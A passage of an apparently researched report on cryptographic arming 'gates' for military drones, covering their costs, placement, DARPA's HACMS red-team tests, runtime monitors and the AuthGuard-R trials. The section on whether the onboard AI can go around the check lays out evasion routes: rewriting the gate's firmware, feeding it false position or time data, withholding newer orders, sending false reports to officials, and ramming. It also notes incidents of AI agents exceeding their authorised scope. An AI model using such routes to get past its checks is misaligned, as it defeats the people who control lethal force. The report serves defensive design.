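American small drones cost several times as much. The Pentagon buys them in bulk through its Drone Dominance Program. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) sets the price at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for one for combat inside buildings and trenches, plus $3,250 for each munition. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones at this stage and more than 200,000 by 2027.

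LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000, though some reports put it nearer $55,000, according to SlashGear's *Deadliest Catch*. Siegel, in *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies*, puts the cost of Russia's Geran-2 at about $80,000 and production at more than 170 a day. Large uncrewed aircraft and vessels can cost millions, and the example below assumes a $10 million aircraft.

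### What each layer costs

Nobody appears to sell a gate of this kind, so its cost can only be estimated. The nearest published figures are for related work on ordinary munitions. The Drone Dominance Program values the safety review of a new munition at about $500,000 per company, excluding the munitions needed for testing. The U.S. Army has offered companies up to $250,000 each to spend three months planning how to fit their payloads to a common drone interface. A gate would cost more to develop, because specialists would also have to spend months trying to defeat it.

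The costs in this table are rough estimates. They assume one-off costs of $5 million for each of the two drones and $20 million for the aircraft, spread over the number made.

| Cost per unit | $500 drone, 1,000,000 made | $35,000 drone, 5,000 made | $10 million aircraft, 100 made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | $2 | $2 | $50 |
| Switch, clock and other board parts | $8 | $20 | $500 |
| Enclosure | $5 (resin only) | $100 | $5,000 |
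| Key loading | $2 | $20 | $500 |
| Testing each unit | $1 | $50 | $2,000 |
| Development, fuze integration and certification | $5 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| False refusals, at 1 per cent | $5 | $350 | Lost missions |
| Total | $28 | $1,542 | About $208,000 |
| Share of the unit's price | 5.6% | 4.4% | 2.1% |

Some of these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the chip would still be a small part of the total. It accounts for 7 per cent of the gate's cost on the $500 drone and about 0.1 per cent on the $35,000 one.

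Most of the gate's cost on the larger machines is engineering, so the cost per machine depends on how many the army buys. If it bought 1,000 of the $35,000 drones instead of 5,000, the gate would cost about $5,500 per drone, or 16 per cent of the price.

The $500 drone gets only a block of resin, which slows a captor but can't detect tampering or erase a key. A $100 tamper-responsive enclosure would raise the gate's cost to $123, about a quarter of the drone's price.

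An aircraft that refuses a valid order can fly home for repair, but a one-way drone that does so in flight is usually lost.

The budget for American small drones leaves more room for protection. S2MARTS requires munitions for at least 36,000 of the 60,000 drones, or 60 per cent. Using the same parts as for the $500 drone, a gate for each munition would cost about $225, mostly for development. That is 3.3 per cent of the $6,750 price of a close-quarters drone and its munition.

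### Two minutes per drone

If a worker needs two minutes per drone to connect the gate, load the verification key and identity number, and check the result, a million drones would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people. Ukraine's 8 million would take about 267,000 hours, or a year's work for 133. At $60 an hour, the two minutes of work would cost $2 per drone, as much as the chip.

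A machine that loads 20 gates at once would cut the time for a million drones to under 1,700 hours. But whoever loads the keys decides who will command the drones. Having a second person watch every loading would double the staff hours. An automated station with the wrong key could load it into thousands of drones before anyone noticed. Inspectors could test a sample from each batch with a signed order. This would expose a gate with the wrong key, but not one that secretly accepts a second key.

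Key loading would hardly slow production of larger drones. UA.News' *Machina receives $9 million for containerized production of LUCAS airframes* reports that one of Machina's robotic cells takes two to five days to make an airframe.

### What cheap drones already carry

Some cheap drones have security features, but these mainly protect the radio link and the flight software. MAVLink's optional message tags make it harder for an outsider to send false commands, and some radios encrypt their traffic. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, appears to offer optional secure boot for its flight software. There seems to be no public count of how many armed drones use this option.

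Secure boot stops someone from quietly installing altered software through an ordinary update, but a captor can often erase everything on the flight computer, including its start-up program, or replace the computer.

The main gap in protection is between the flight computer and the fuze. The Drone Dominance Program's minimum requirements for a munition include a visible safe-or-armed indicator, a timer that prevents arming too close to the launch point, and "command-based arming capability". They don't require a signature on the arming command, so an attacker who controls the flight computer may be able to send that command. S2MARTS doesn't require an encrypted or authenticated radio link either, though it does require companies to meet a cybersecurity standard for their own information systems.

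Small drones already carry the hardware that a gate would control. Vector sells a one-way attack drone as a set with a remote control and a high-voltage electronic safe-and-arm device (Terrill, 2026, *Vector introduces ready-to-go one-way attack drone*). The army is already paying for a device that can block the firing circuit, and an order check would add one more condition to it.

### The case for mass and speed

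Officials who promote cheap drones mostly talk about quantity. Travis Metz, who manages the Drone Dominance Program, told senators that its purchases would lower prices and raise production, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress to imagine what the Army could do "if we weren't bound by the red tape", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The US military is 3D-printing warheads* (2026). A signed-order check would add the kind of requirement that slows production, though neither official was discussing such checks.

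Fitting 8 million FPV drones with $28 gates would cost $224 million, enough to buy 448,000 more drones at $500 each. If 1 per cent of the gates wrongly refused a valid order, 80,000 attacks would fail as a result. An army fighting for survival could reasonably decide that it needs the extra drones more than the gates.

Delay may cost a manufacturer more than the gate. Under the S2MARTS terms, the government cuts payment by 20 per cent for drones and munitions that arrive more than five months after the order. On an order for 8,000 close-quarters drones with the minimum number of munitions, that would be about $8.7 million, or $1,090 per drone. The safety review of a munition takes about 45 days, so a late change to the fuze could easily make the manufacturer miss the deadline. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that companies had only about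 five weeks to deliver the 120 armed drones they needed to enter the latest competition.

A captor may also have little reason to bypass the gate on a cheap drone. If the work takes ten hours at $60 an hour, it costs $600, more than a new $500 drone. At that rate, the gate only has to resist for about eight hours before building a replacement becomes cheaper. On a $35,000 drone, it would have to resist for about 580 hours.

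### The case for locking them anyway

A drone's price is a poor measure of its value to an attacker. The $400 drone in Chiu's report destroyed a $19 million helicopter. A captor who is short of drones at the front might well spend ten hours working on one that could do the same.

A depot with tens of thousands of unlocked attack drones would immediately arm a domestic faction that can't wait five months for delivery. The faction may not need many soldiers to use them. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, whose winning model can fly itself to a target the operator selects. S2MARTS lists letting one operator control several drones among the features of particular interest, which would leave even fewer people able to refuse an unlawful order.

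A large fleet is still a problem for the defender, because a faction doesn't have to convert all of it. If each gate takes an hour to bypass, 100 technicians can convert 800 drones in an eight-hour day. Converting a stock of 60,000 would take 75 days at that rate, but 800 armed drones might be enough to seize a capital. A faction could also buy civilian drones, though military warheads would be much harder to buy.

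Drone production may leave some room for protection, despite claims that it leaves none. The Drone Dominance Program already restricts where parts come from more tightly than the law requires, including a ban on batteries and motors from certain countries. Officials quoted by Harper say the latest drones are still cheaper and more capable than those in the first round. This is the programme's own assessment, but it suggests that prices can keep falling under a demanding rule if every competitor has to follow it.

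The Pentagon also seems willing to pay for features it wants. It originally planned for the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 over four rounds, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance's 'More Complex' Phase 3* reports a budget of at least $450 million for about 60,000 drones in the third round. That is about $7,500 each, although the total may include munitions and ground equipment.

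### A gate in the launch box

The army could save money by putting the gate in the equipment that launches or controls the drones. S2MARTS requires one set of ground equipment for every 20 drones, so 60,000 drones would need 3,000 gates. Even a well-protected gate at $2,000 would add only $100 per drone, and soldiers could reuse it with the next 20.

Sharing a gate also reduces the attacker's work. The faction with 5,000 drones and 100 technicians needed about 63 working days when every drone had its own gate. If every 20 drones share a launch box, the same technicians have only 250 gates to bypass and, at ten hours per gate, finish in about three days.

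A captor who finds a drone without its launch box may not have to bypass any check. On a simple FPV drone, the captor can replace the radio receiver and use another controller. A launch box, like any check in the launcher, also leaves the warhead unprotected.

### Activating drones in batches

Alternatively, drones could leave the factory with locked fuzes, and an activation station at the depot could unlock them one crate at a time. The station would check the officials' signed order and send each fuze its own secret unlocking code. The fuze would only compare that code with a stored value, which takes a simpler chip than verifying a signature. But headquarters would have to protect the list of codes, and anyone who extracted a code from a fuze could unlock that fuze.

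Batches also save officials time. If an official needs one minute to read and approve an order, approving separate orders for a million drones would take about 16,700 hours. With one order for each batch of 1,000 drones, it would take about 17 hours.

Anyone who seizes an active batch can use all the drones in it until the activation expires. Short activations limit this risk, but troops under attack will want a supply of drones ready to use. In a war like Ukraine's, an army uses so many drones that it might have to keep much of its stock active. Batch activation would work better in peacetime, when an army can keep most of its drones locked in storage.

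### A gate only in the warhead module

The most promising compromise may be a gate in the munition's safe-and-arm device. The drone would stay cheap and unlocked, and its maker could redesign it without changing the gate. Harper reports that the latest competition involved 23 drone models from 19 companies, and Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the Pentagon's parallel munitions contest had five winners. Fitting gates to five makers' munitions would be simpler than redesigning 23 drones, although the safety board still reviews each munition together with the drone that carries it.

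The U.S. Army's designs make a shared gate even easier. The Army's *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* describes HEX-ESAD, a safe-and-arm device that snaps together with interchangeable warheads. If engineers put the gate in that device, one gate design could serve several kinds of munition.

Training munitions would need gates too, because the Drone Dominance Program requires them to use the same safe-and-arm device as live ones. Soldiers could then practise with signed orders, but a faction could also use the training munitions to learn how to defeat the gate without handling explosives.

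Parts that snap together also come apart easily, so a soldier could swap a locked safe-and-arm device for an unlocked one, as with standard artillery fuzes. The manufacturer could prevent this by sealing the gate and the explosive into one unit, but the system would then lose the interchangeable parts that make it cheap. The Drone Dominance Program prefers munitions that arrive fully assembled but also accepts ones that soldiers fill with explosive themselves. In munitions that soldiers fill, the gate could protect only the safe-and-arm device, because the explosive is supplied separately and a faction could use it without the device.

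## Whether the onboard AI can go around the check

Wherever the check is installed, the drone's AI handles almost everything else, including steering, aiming and reporting to headquarters. A separate circuit controls whether the warhead can arm. An AI that acts by mistake, or for someone who has taken over the drone, could get around that circuit in three ways.

The onboard AI could tamper with the gate's circuitry, for example by rewriting the gate's program over a data line. It could give false information to the gate or to the officials, so that a valid order permits the wrong attack. Or it could do the damage through an action the gate doesn't check, such as ramming. Physically separating the gate from the AI protects only the circuitry.

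In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope. These incidents are a reason to plan for an uncooperative AI, but they happened in software environments with no hardware interlock, so they are poor evidence of whether an AI could get past a physical switch.

### The gate as a reference monitor

Since the 1970s, computer-security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" for a component that decides whether each protected action may happen. The component must check every protected action, be impossible to alter, and be small enough to verify completely.

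On a drone, every arming attempt passes through the gate only if all current to the firing circuit must cross the gate's switch. Engineers can check this on the wiring diagram, but they must include easily overlooked connections, such as a test connector, a self-destruct circuit or a maintenance bypass.

The AI can't rewire the gate, but it can change the order check if the flight computer can load firmware into the gate or reach its debugging port. Muench got past the RP2350's signature check with a brief voltage dip, and a flight computer that controls the gate's supply voltage might be able to produce such dips. The gate therefore needs its own voltage regulator and clock, and an update port that is physically disconnected in flight.

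Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation. The gate's job is much simpler, because it only has to read an order, verify a signature, compare a few values and close a switch. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that proving the correctness of the seL4 kernel, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code, took 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years. At that rate, a 2,000-line gate program would need about 96,000 lines of proof and a little over two person-years.

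The code that reads orders needs the most care. DARPA's *HACMS* attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. An AI could send the gate 25 malformed 5,000-byte orders a second, or 90,000 an hour, over an internal link that carries a million bits a second. A format that fixes each field's position and length leaves fewer opportunities for a mistake.

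### DARPA's tests with hostile software on board

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether verified software could contain an attacker who already controlled part of an aircraft. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about ten metres long that can fly with or without pilots.

At the start, a red team of professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The hackers cut the quadcopter off from its operator in mid-flight and flew it themselves. They also reached the helicopter's flight-control computer, although, according to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

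The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team spent another six weeks on it and failed to break in.

The next phase is more relevant to an onboard AI. The researchers installed seL4 on each aircraft's mission computer as a separation kernel. A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and allows only the communication between them that the designers have specified. On the quadcopter, one partition held the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux and unverified camera software. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way.

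The red team received administrator rights in the Linux partition, so it could run any program there. A hostile AI would be in much the same position, with full control of its own software and a few permitted channels to everything else. After six weeks the team had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted either aircraft. In one test it attacked the quadcopter from inside in flight and destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

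Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes an April 2017 comparison of two versions of the quadcopter. On the version with a known weakness, attackers moved from the camera software to the encryption keys, replaced them, and landed the drone in mock enemy territory. On the secure version, they saw only blank memory. They then overloaded their own partition until it crashed, and the operator restarted it by radio within seconds.

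In its final demonstration on 9 February 2017, the helicopter flew its course by itself and the safety pilot did not touch the controls, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In one planned attack, a tampered maintenance device in a USB port repeatedly commanded the camera to fold away. The attack worked on the original software but not on the new version. DARPA emphasises that the red team also attacked the helicopter with two test pilots on board. The six-week tests are better evidence than the final demonstration because the hackers could choose their own attacks during those six weeks.

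On 6 August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter. They failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* and Gernot (2021), who writes for the seL4 team. DARPA (2025) says nobody has hacked the system yet, but the agency is judging its own program, and its claim covers only the kinds of attack that people have tried.

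The tests excluded physical access and hardware attacks, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. Rockwell Collins gives Rowhammer as an example of an attack outside the proof, in which a program reads parts of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. This requires no physical access, so an AI that shares a memory chip with the order check might be able to alter the check even if the kernel is perfect. A gate with its own processor and memory avoids this problem.

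The proof also didn't cover drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware. A faulty communications driver made the quadcopter fail under heavy load, and fixing it took the team at least a person-month. In a gate, the code that operates the switch is a driver, so engineers would have to verify it separately.

The proven part of the gate holds against any attacker, however capable, as long as the proof is correct and its assumptions are true. But a more capable AI may be better than the HACMS red team at finding a false assumption.

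### Overriding the AI in flight

An AI that can't alter protected code can still send harmful commands through permitted channels. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS didn't consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure. Monitoring the aircraft in flight is a partial remedy.

Runtime assurance combines such a monitor with a simple backup controller. A complex controller, such as an AI, normally flies the aircraft. When the aircraft is about to break a limit, the monitor gives control to the backup. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, but not the AI.

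The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. If an aircraft approaches a boundary at speed v, the system takes time τ to react and the aircraft can slow down at rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, needs a distance d of 165 metres to stop. A monitor that intervened only when the aircraft was 100 metres from the boundary would be too late to stop it from crossing.

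The HACMS helicopter carried a monitor of this kind, a geo-fence that kept it inside a rectangle on the map. The geo-fence rejected any uploaded route that left the rectangle and checked the helicopter's position and velocity in flight. In the second planned attack of the final demonstration, Boeing altered the camera software to imitate a camera tampered with before delivery. The helicopter was set to circle the point the camera was aimed at, and the altered software reported a point on a mountain just outside the rectangle. The geo-fence made the helicopter loiter before it reached the boundary.

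The geo-fence worked without detecting the false camera data because it relied on the helicopter's own position and velocity. This result is encouraging, but the test covered one planned attack against a very simple limit. The researchers also developed verified software to determine whether the helicopter was on the ground, but they tested it only in simulation because demonstrating a compromised version near the ground would have been too dangerous.

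The order check is easier to build than most runtime assurance systems because a gate that rejects an order only has to leave its switch open, while a backup controller has to fly the aircraft. But a gate in the fuze can't limit where the drone goes, as a geo-fence can.

### AuthGuard-R

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a defence that adds a signature to this kind of supervision for robots controlled by language models. The model may propose actions but can't expand its own permissions. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits and an expiry time. A conventional program compares every proposed action with the signed mission, and a separate safety check looks for physical hazards. The robot acts only if the action passes both checks. For high-risk actions, the mission can require a threshold signature.

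Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe. The safety check alone allowed all 11, but the two checks together blocked them all and still accepted seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials in which they tried to divert two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, from the signed mission. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials, and AuthGuard-R rejected it each time.

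The 109 rejected actions covered only five broad kinds of violation, and the program always gives the same answer to the same input, so the experiment is closer to testing a few rules many times than to testing 109 different attacks. The rejections therefore can't be treated as independent, which they would need to be to show with 95 per cent confidence that the check fails less than 2.7 per cent of the time. The experiment also used no robot or simulator, and the program is a prototype of about 1,800 lines of Python. The paper's security proofs assume that the program works correctly and cannot be bypassed. On a weapon, a switch in the firing circuit could prevent a bypass.

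A signature also doesn't show that a mission is safe or correctly written, as Chepuri and Srivastava stress. In one early run, the check allowed a robot to return to base when it shouldn't have, because the signed mission left out the condition that the battery had to be low. Once the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action. A gate on a weapon would likewise enforce a badly written order exactly as the officials signed it.

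### False information for the gate and the officials

A gate can also make the wrong decision because its information is wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose location system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103. The check then approves a permitted action in the wrong room.

A drone's order may permit arming only within a certain area. If the gate gets the drone's position from the flight computer, the AI can send it coordinates inside that area wherever the drone actually is. A satellite receiver wired directly to the gate prevents this, although an enemy could still spoof the satellite signal.

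A time limit is a rougher check that needs no receiver. If a drone flies at no more than 20 metres a second and the gate permits arming only in the first ten minutes after launch, the drone can arm no more than 12 kilometres from the launch point, ignoring wind. The gate would need its own clock and launch sensor.

The AI could also mislead the gate by withholding messages. Suppose the officials sign order 18 for one area, then change their minds and sign order 19 for another. If orders reach the gate through the flight computer, the AI can deliver order 18 and withhold order 19. It could withhold a revocation in the same way. Giving the gate its own radio receiver would prevent this but add some cost and weight.

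| Information | How the AI could falsify it | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Sets the gate's clock | A clock only the gate controls |
| Position | Sends false coordinates | A receiver wired to the gate, or a time limit after launch |
| Latest order | Withholds a newer one | A radio receiver wired to the gate |
| Nature of the target | Sends the officials a false report | Another drone, a satellite or people nearby |

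The onboard AI may be able to mislead the officials more easily than the gate. Suppose it reports that a lorry carrying patients is carrying missiles, and three officials sign an order based on that report. The gate verifies that the order is genuine and lets the warhead arm.

Requiring more signatures helps little if every official relies on the same report. For example, if three officials each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a report is false, and each judges independent evidence, all three will miss the error one time in eight. That may rise to nearly half the time if they all see the same convincing evidence.

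The camera could sign each image before the AI receives it, so that the AI couldn't alter it unnoticed. The AI would still choose where to point the camera and which images to send. A second drone with a different AI would be a better check if the two don't share a weakness.

Software at headquarters can cause the same problem if it drafts the orders. AuthGuard-R lets a language model suggest the contents of a mission, but a conventional program checks the format and the operator has to confirm the result. If several officials sign an order, each signing device should display the area, times and other limits directly from the message it is about to sign. Otherwise, an official could read a summary that looks accurate and sign a much broader order.

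### Replacing the AI

A captor or faction might install a different AI. Measured boot can reveal this by recording which software a computer starts. Each program computes a hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip combines that hash with a stored value R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next program)).

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Software can add to R but can't set it to a chosen value, so a program that runs later can't remove an earlier entry. If the designers include the AI model's weights in R, changing a single weight changes R. Reading a 20-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second would add 20 seconds to each start.

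For attestation, the chip signs R together with a random number from headquarters and sends back the result. If R isn't on the list of approved values, the officials can refuse to sign an order for that drone.

Attestation shows which software started, not what it is doing now. R stays the same if an attacker takes over a program after it starts, or if the approved AI pursues a goal nobody intended. A captor could leave the original computer connected to answer headquarters and fly the drone with a second computer. The captor could also extract the attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did with TEE.fail, and use it to sign false reports.

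A gate in the fuze checks an order the same way whichever AI delivers it, so it doesn't need to identify the AI that is flying. The AuthGuard-R trials support this on a small scale. Qwen2.5 7B proposed unauthorised actions in 86 of 120 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 23 of 120, and the check rejected all of them. Making the gate depend on attestation of the AI would add code that must be verified, and a routine AI update could lock the weapon by mistake.

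Which AI is onboard matters more once a valid order arrives, because a replacement AI could then use the armed warhead against a different target in the permitted area. Attestation is therefore most useful to officials deciding whether to sign the order.

### Keeping AI output from triggering force directly

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a general rule of "non-self-execution", under which "model output cannot directly trigger kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action".

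In one design, commercial AI models analyse data and suggest options. State-controlled software chooses which model to use, applies the state's rules and sends difficult cases to higher levels of review. A separate authorisation layer then requires a designated person or institution to approve anything consequential before it happens. The state can replace a model without changing this layer.

Wei and Shu are mainly concerned that an AI company could restrict what an army does, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and they don't specify hardware to enforce the rule. They argue that putting a person somewhere in the process isn't enough, because people also need to be able to reject the AI's output and see which model and data produced it.

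An order check would enforce part of their rule, because no AI output could arm the warhead without a signed order, even if the AI controlled the flight computer. But if the officials permit a drone to arm anywhere in a ten-square-kilometre area for two hours, the AI may still choose the target and the moment of attack within those limits. Its output would then directly trigger force.

To follow the rule strictly, the officials would have to approve each target after the AI selected it. That requires a working link when an enemy is most likely to jam it. They could instead name the target in an order signed before launch, but a simple gate can't recognise targets, so it would have to rely on the AI to identify the named one.

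## When the platform itself is the weapon

A gate in the fuze controls only whether the warhead can arm. A drone, vehicle or vessel can also do harm by hitting something, burning its fuel, stopping where others need to pass, jamming radios, or showing other weapons where to fire. None of these actions needs power in the firing circuit, so a captor, a faction or a misbehaving AI can carry them out even when the gate works as designed.

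*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurgent who disables a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system and sends the car into the gates of a military base. Lundgren and Wood would say the car is used as an autonomous weapon but isn't one, so that rules for weapons don't extend to civilian vehicles. But if the law requires order checks only in weapons, an army's cargo drones and supply boats won't have them, and a faction could use those vehicles for ramming too.

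### Harm without a warhead

Military planners often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A warhead gate acts only on the "engage" step, so a reconnaissance drone can still find and track a target, then pass the coordinates to a howitzer. If the howitzer's shells have their own gates, they need a signed order too, so this gap shrinks as more of an army's weapons carry gates.

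Jamming is harder to tie to a specific target because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, many jamming and spoofing attacks deny navigation or communication across a whole area. A designer could put a gate on a dedicated jammer's power supply, but a drone's ordinary transmitter could still disturb nearby receivers on the same frequency.

A vessel can block a narrow channel by sinking in it, and a drone can close a runway by landing on it. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that large numbers of drones can also use up air defences and tie them to one place, even if they do little direct harm.

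Collision is already a standard way to destroy small drones. The US Marine Corps' Anvil quadcopter destroyed several kinds in a test on 10 March 2026, according to Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026). Anvil tracks its target autonomously and intercepts it on an operator's command. The original model rams the target, while the Anvil-M variant has a fire-control system that arms and detonates an explosive charge, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Anduril launching Anvil-M munition variant of interceptor platform*. A warhead gate could lock the charge in Anvil-M but would not disable the original Anvil, which has no explosive charge.

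Even where an interceptor carries explosives, locking them may not stop it from bringing down its target. Ukraine's P1-SUN flies at about 350 km/h with a small charge in its nose, and pilots say the impact alone is often enough to bring down a drone, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026). Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist quoted in RUSI's *Russian drone skewers Ukrainian aircraft in mid-air* (2026), says leaving out the warhead may let the owner recover and reuse the interceptor. Armies therefore have a reason to build more drones without warheads, which a warhead lock can't stop.

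Ramming works best on light targets. Russia's Yolka interceptor has no warhead, and its manual lists targets such as FPV drones and bomber drones up to two metres across, according to NV's *OSINT analysts detail features of Russia’s Yolka interceptor drone*. Operators need to launch at least three Yolkas against a large long-range drone. Russia's defence ministry says its foam-bodied Sokol-I can also destroy drones by impact. Rozouvan (2026), in *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*, notes that the ministry did not say how effective the impact is.

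Small boats have done much less damage by ramming ships. In July 2024 an uncrewed boat hit a tanker in the Red Sea twice, but the ship and crew were safe, according to ABC News' *A suspected attack by Yemen's Houthi rebels strikes a ship*. The tanker was apparently the Bentley I, and the US military reported no damage to it, according to Argus Media's *Yemen’s Houthis attack three ships in Red Sea*. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Launch New Wave of Attacks* (2024) describes the craft as a bomb boat that failed to explode, so the incident was in effect a test of ramming without a warhead.

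The following May, a crew left a small boat near Iran's Kish Island to ram a merchant ship. Nobody reported an explosion or injuries, and the ship later continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Boat Rams a Merchant Vessel off Iran* (2025).

Boats that explode are far more dangerous. Newdick (2026) reports in *Navy's GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* that a US Navy drone boat blew a hole in a retired warship during a July 2026 exercise. In July 2025, two drone boats and a missile struck the cargo ship Magic Seas. The naval information centre JMIC (2025) says damage, fires and flooding forced the crew to abandon ship. The missile makes it hard to tell how much of that damage the boats caused.

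### Comparing impact with explosives

The kinetic energy of an object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.184 megajoules (MJ), by the convention given in Wikipedia's *TNT equivalent*.

| Platform | Mass | Speed | Energy of motion | Equivalent in TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | 200 kg | 50 m/s | 0.25 MJ | 0.06 kg |
| Vessel | 100 tonnes | 15 m/s | 11 MJ | 2.7 kg |
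| Aircraft | 20 tonnes | 250 m/s | 625 MJ | 150 kg |

If the attack drone carries 50 kg of TNT, the explosion releases about 209 MJ, more than 800 times the energy of the impact. The aircraft can deliver three times the energy of that warhead without any explosive.

Damage depends on how quickly the energy arrives and what it hits, as well as how much there is. An explosion takes well under a millisecond and sends a shock wave and fragments in all directions, so it can kill people many metres away. A collision harms mainly what is in the platform's path, but it concentrates its energy there.

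A two-tonne car at 15 m/s carries about 0.23 MJ, slightly less than the attack drone. It can still kill many people in a crowd, because each impact takes only a little of its energy and the engine replaces what is lost.

The container ship Dali shows how much the damage from a collision depends on the target. On 26 March 2024 it struck a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, and the bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Loose Wire Caused Dali's Deadly Bridge Strike* (2025) puts the ship's speed at about 6.5 knots, and KSL's *Misplaced wire label, other mishaps likely caused collision, Baltimore bridge collapse* (2025) gives its weight as 213 million pounds, or about 97,000 tonnes. Its energy was therefore about 540 MJ, less than that of the aircraft in the table, but its momentum (mass times speed) was about 65 times the aircraft's, which made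 it far harder for the pier to stop.

The bridge was also unusually vulnerable. KSL reports that the bridge's risk of collapse was 30 times the acceptable level. A much smaller ship, the Blue Nagoya, hit the same bridge in 1980 and caused only minor damage, according to *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

An aircraft's fuel can matter more than its motion. Jet fuel releases about 43 MJ per kilogram when it burns, ten times as much as TNT, though over minutes instead of an instant. Five tonnes of it would give the 20-tonne aircraft about 215,000 MJ, more than 300 times the energy of its motion. NIST (2005) attributes the collapse of the World Trade Center towers to damage from the aircraft combined with the fires that followed. Like the 20-tonne aircraft, those airliners had no warheads, though they were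 much larger.

A warhead gate therefore removes most of the harm from small attack drones, explosive boats, and mines and other munitions that lie in wait. It removes far less from a large aircraft, a heavy ship, or a ground vehicle near crowds, and none from an interceptor without a warhead, a dedicated jammer or an unarmed reconnaissance drone. Fast missiles fall in between. A one-tonne missile at 800 m/s carries 320 MJ of kinetic energy even if its warhead stays locked, but it has to hit its target directly for that energy to do damage.

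### Gates on launch and movement

To cover more of these actions, a designer can apply the order check to the platform's movement as well as its warhead.

| Gate on | Harm it can limit | What the gate has to control | Result of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Explosion | Firing circuit | The attack fails |
| Launch or engine start | Everything after departure | Launcher or motor supply | The platform stays put |
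| Area | Harm outside a boundary | Steering, using a trusted position | The platform turns back or stops |
| Speed | Force of a collision | Throttle and brakes | The platform slows, and an aircraft may stall |

A launch or engine gate prevents the most kinds of misuse with the simplest hardware. If the platform can't leave, it can't ram a target, jam signals or spot for artillery. But a captor can often replace the part that contains the gate. On a small electric drone, that may mean fitting ordinary motor controllers, which are cheap and easy to buy. The gate would be more useful against a faction that has to convert thousands of drones in a few days.

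An engine gate could also prevent some accidents. According to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* (2025), a US Navy drone boat under tow in June 2025 suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy ended the test early. A gate that disconnected the engine during towing could have prevented the capsizing, whatever the drone boat's software commanded.

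An area limit would work like the geo-fence on DARPA's helicopter. Speed limits are simpler, and they are effective because energy depends on the square of speed, so halving a vehicle's speed cuts the energy of a collision by three-quarters. Speed limits aren't enough for very heavy platforms. The Dali would have had to slow to about one knot to carry no more energy than the 100-tonne vessel in the table, and most large ships can't steer properly at that speed.

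### When permission runs out on the move

A warhead gate is safe when its switch is open, and a parked or moored platform can stay where it is. Once the platform is moving, cutting its power may create a new danger.

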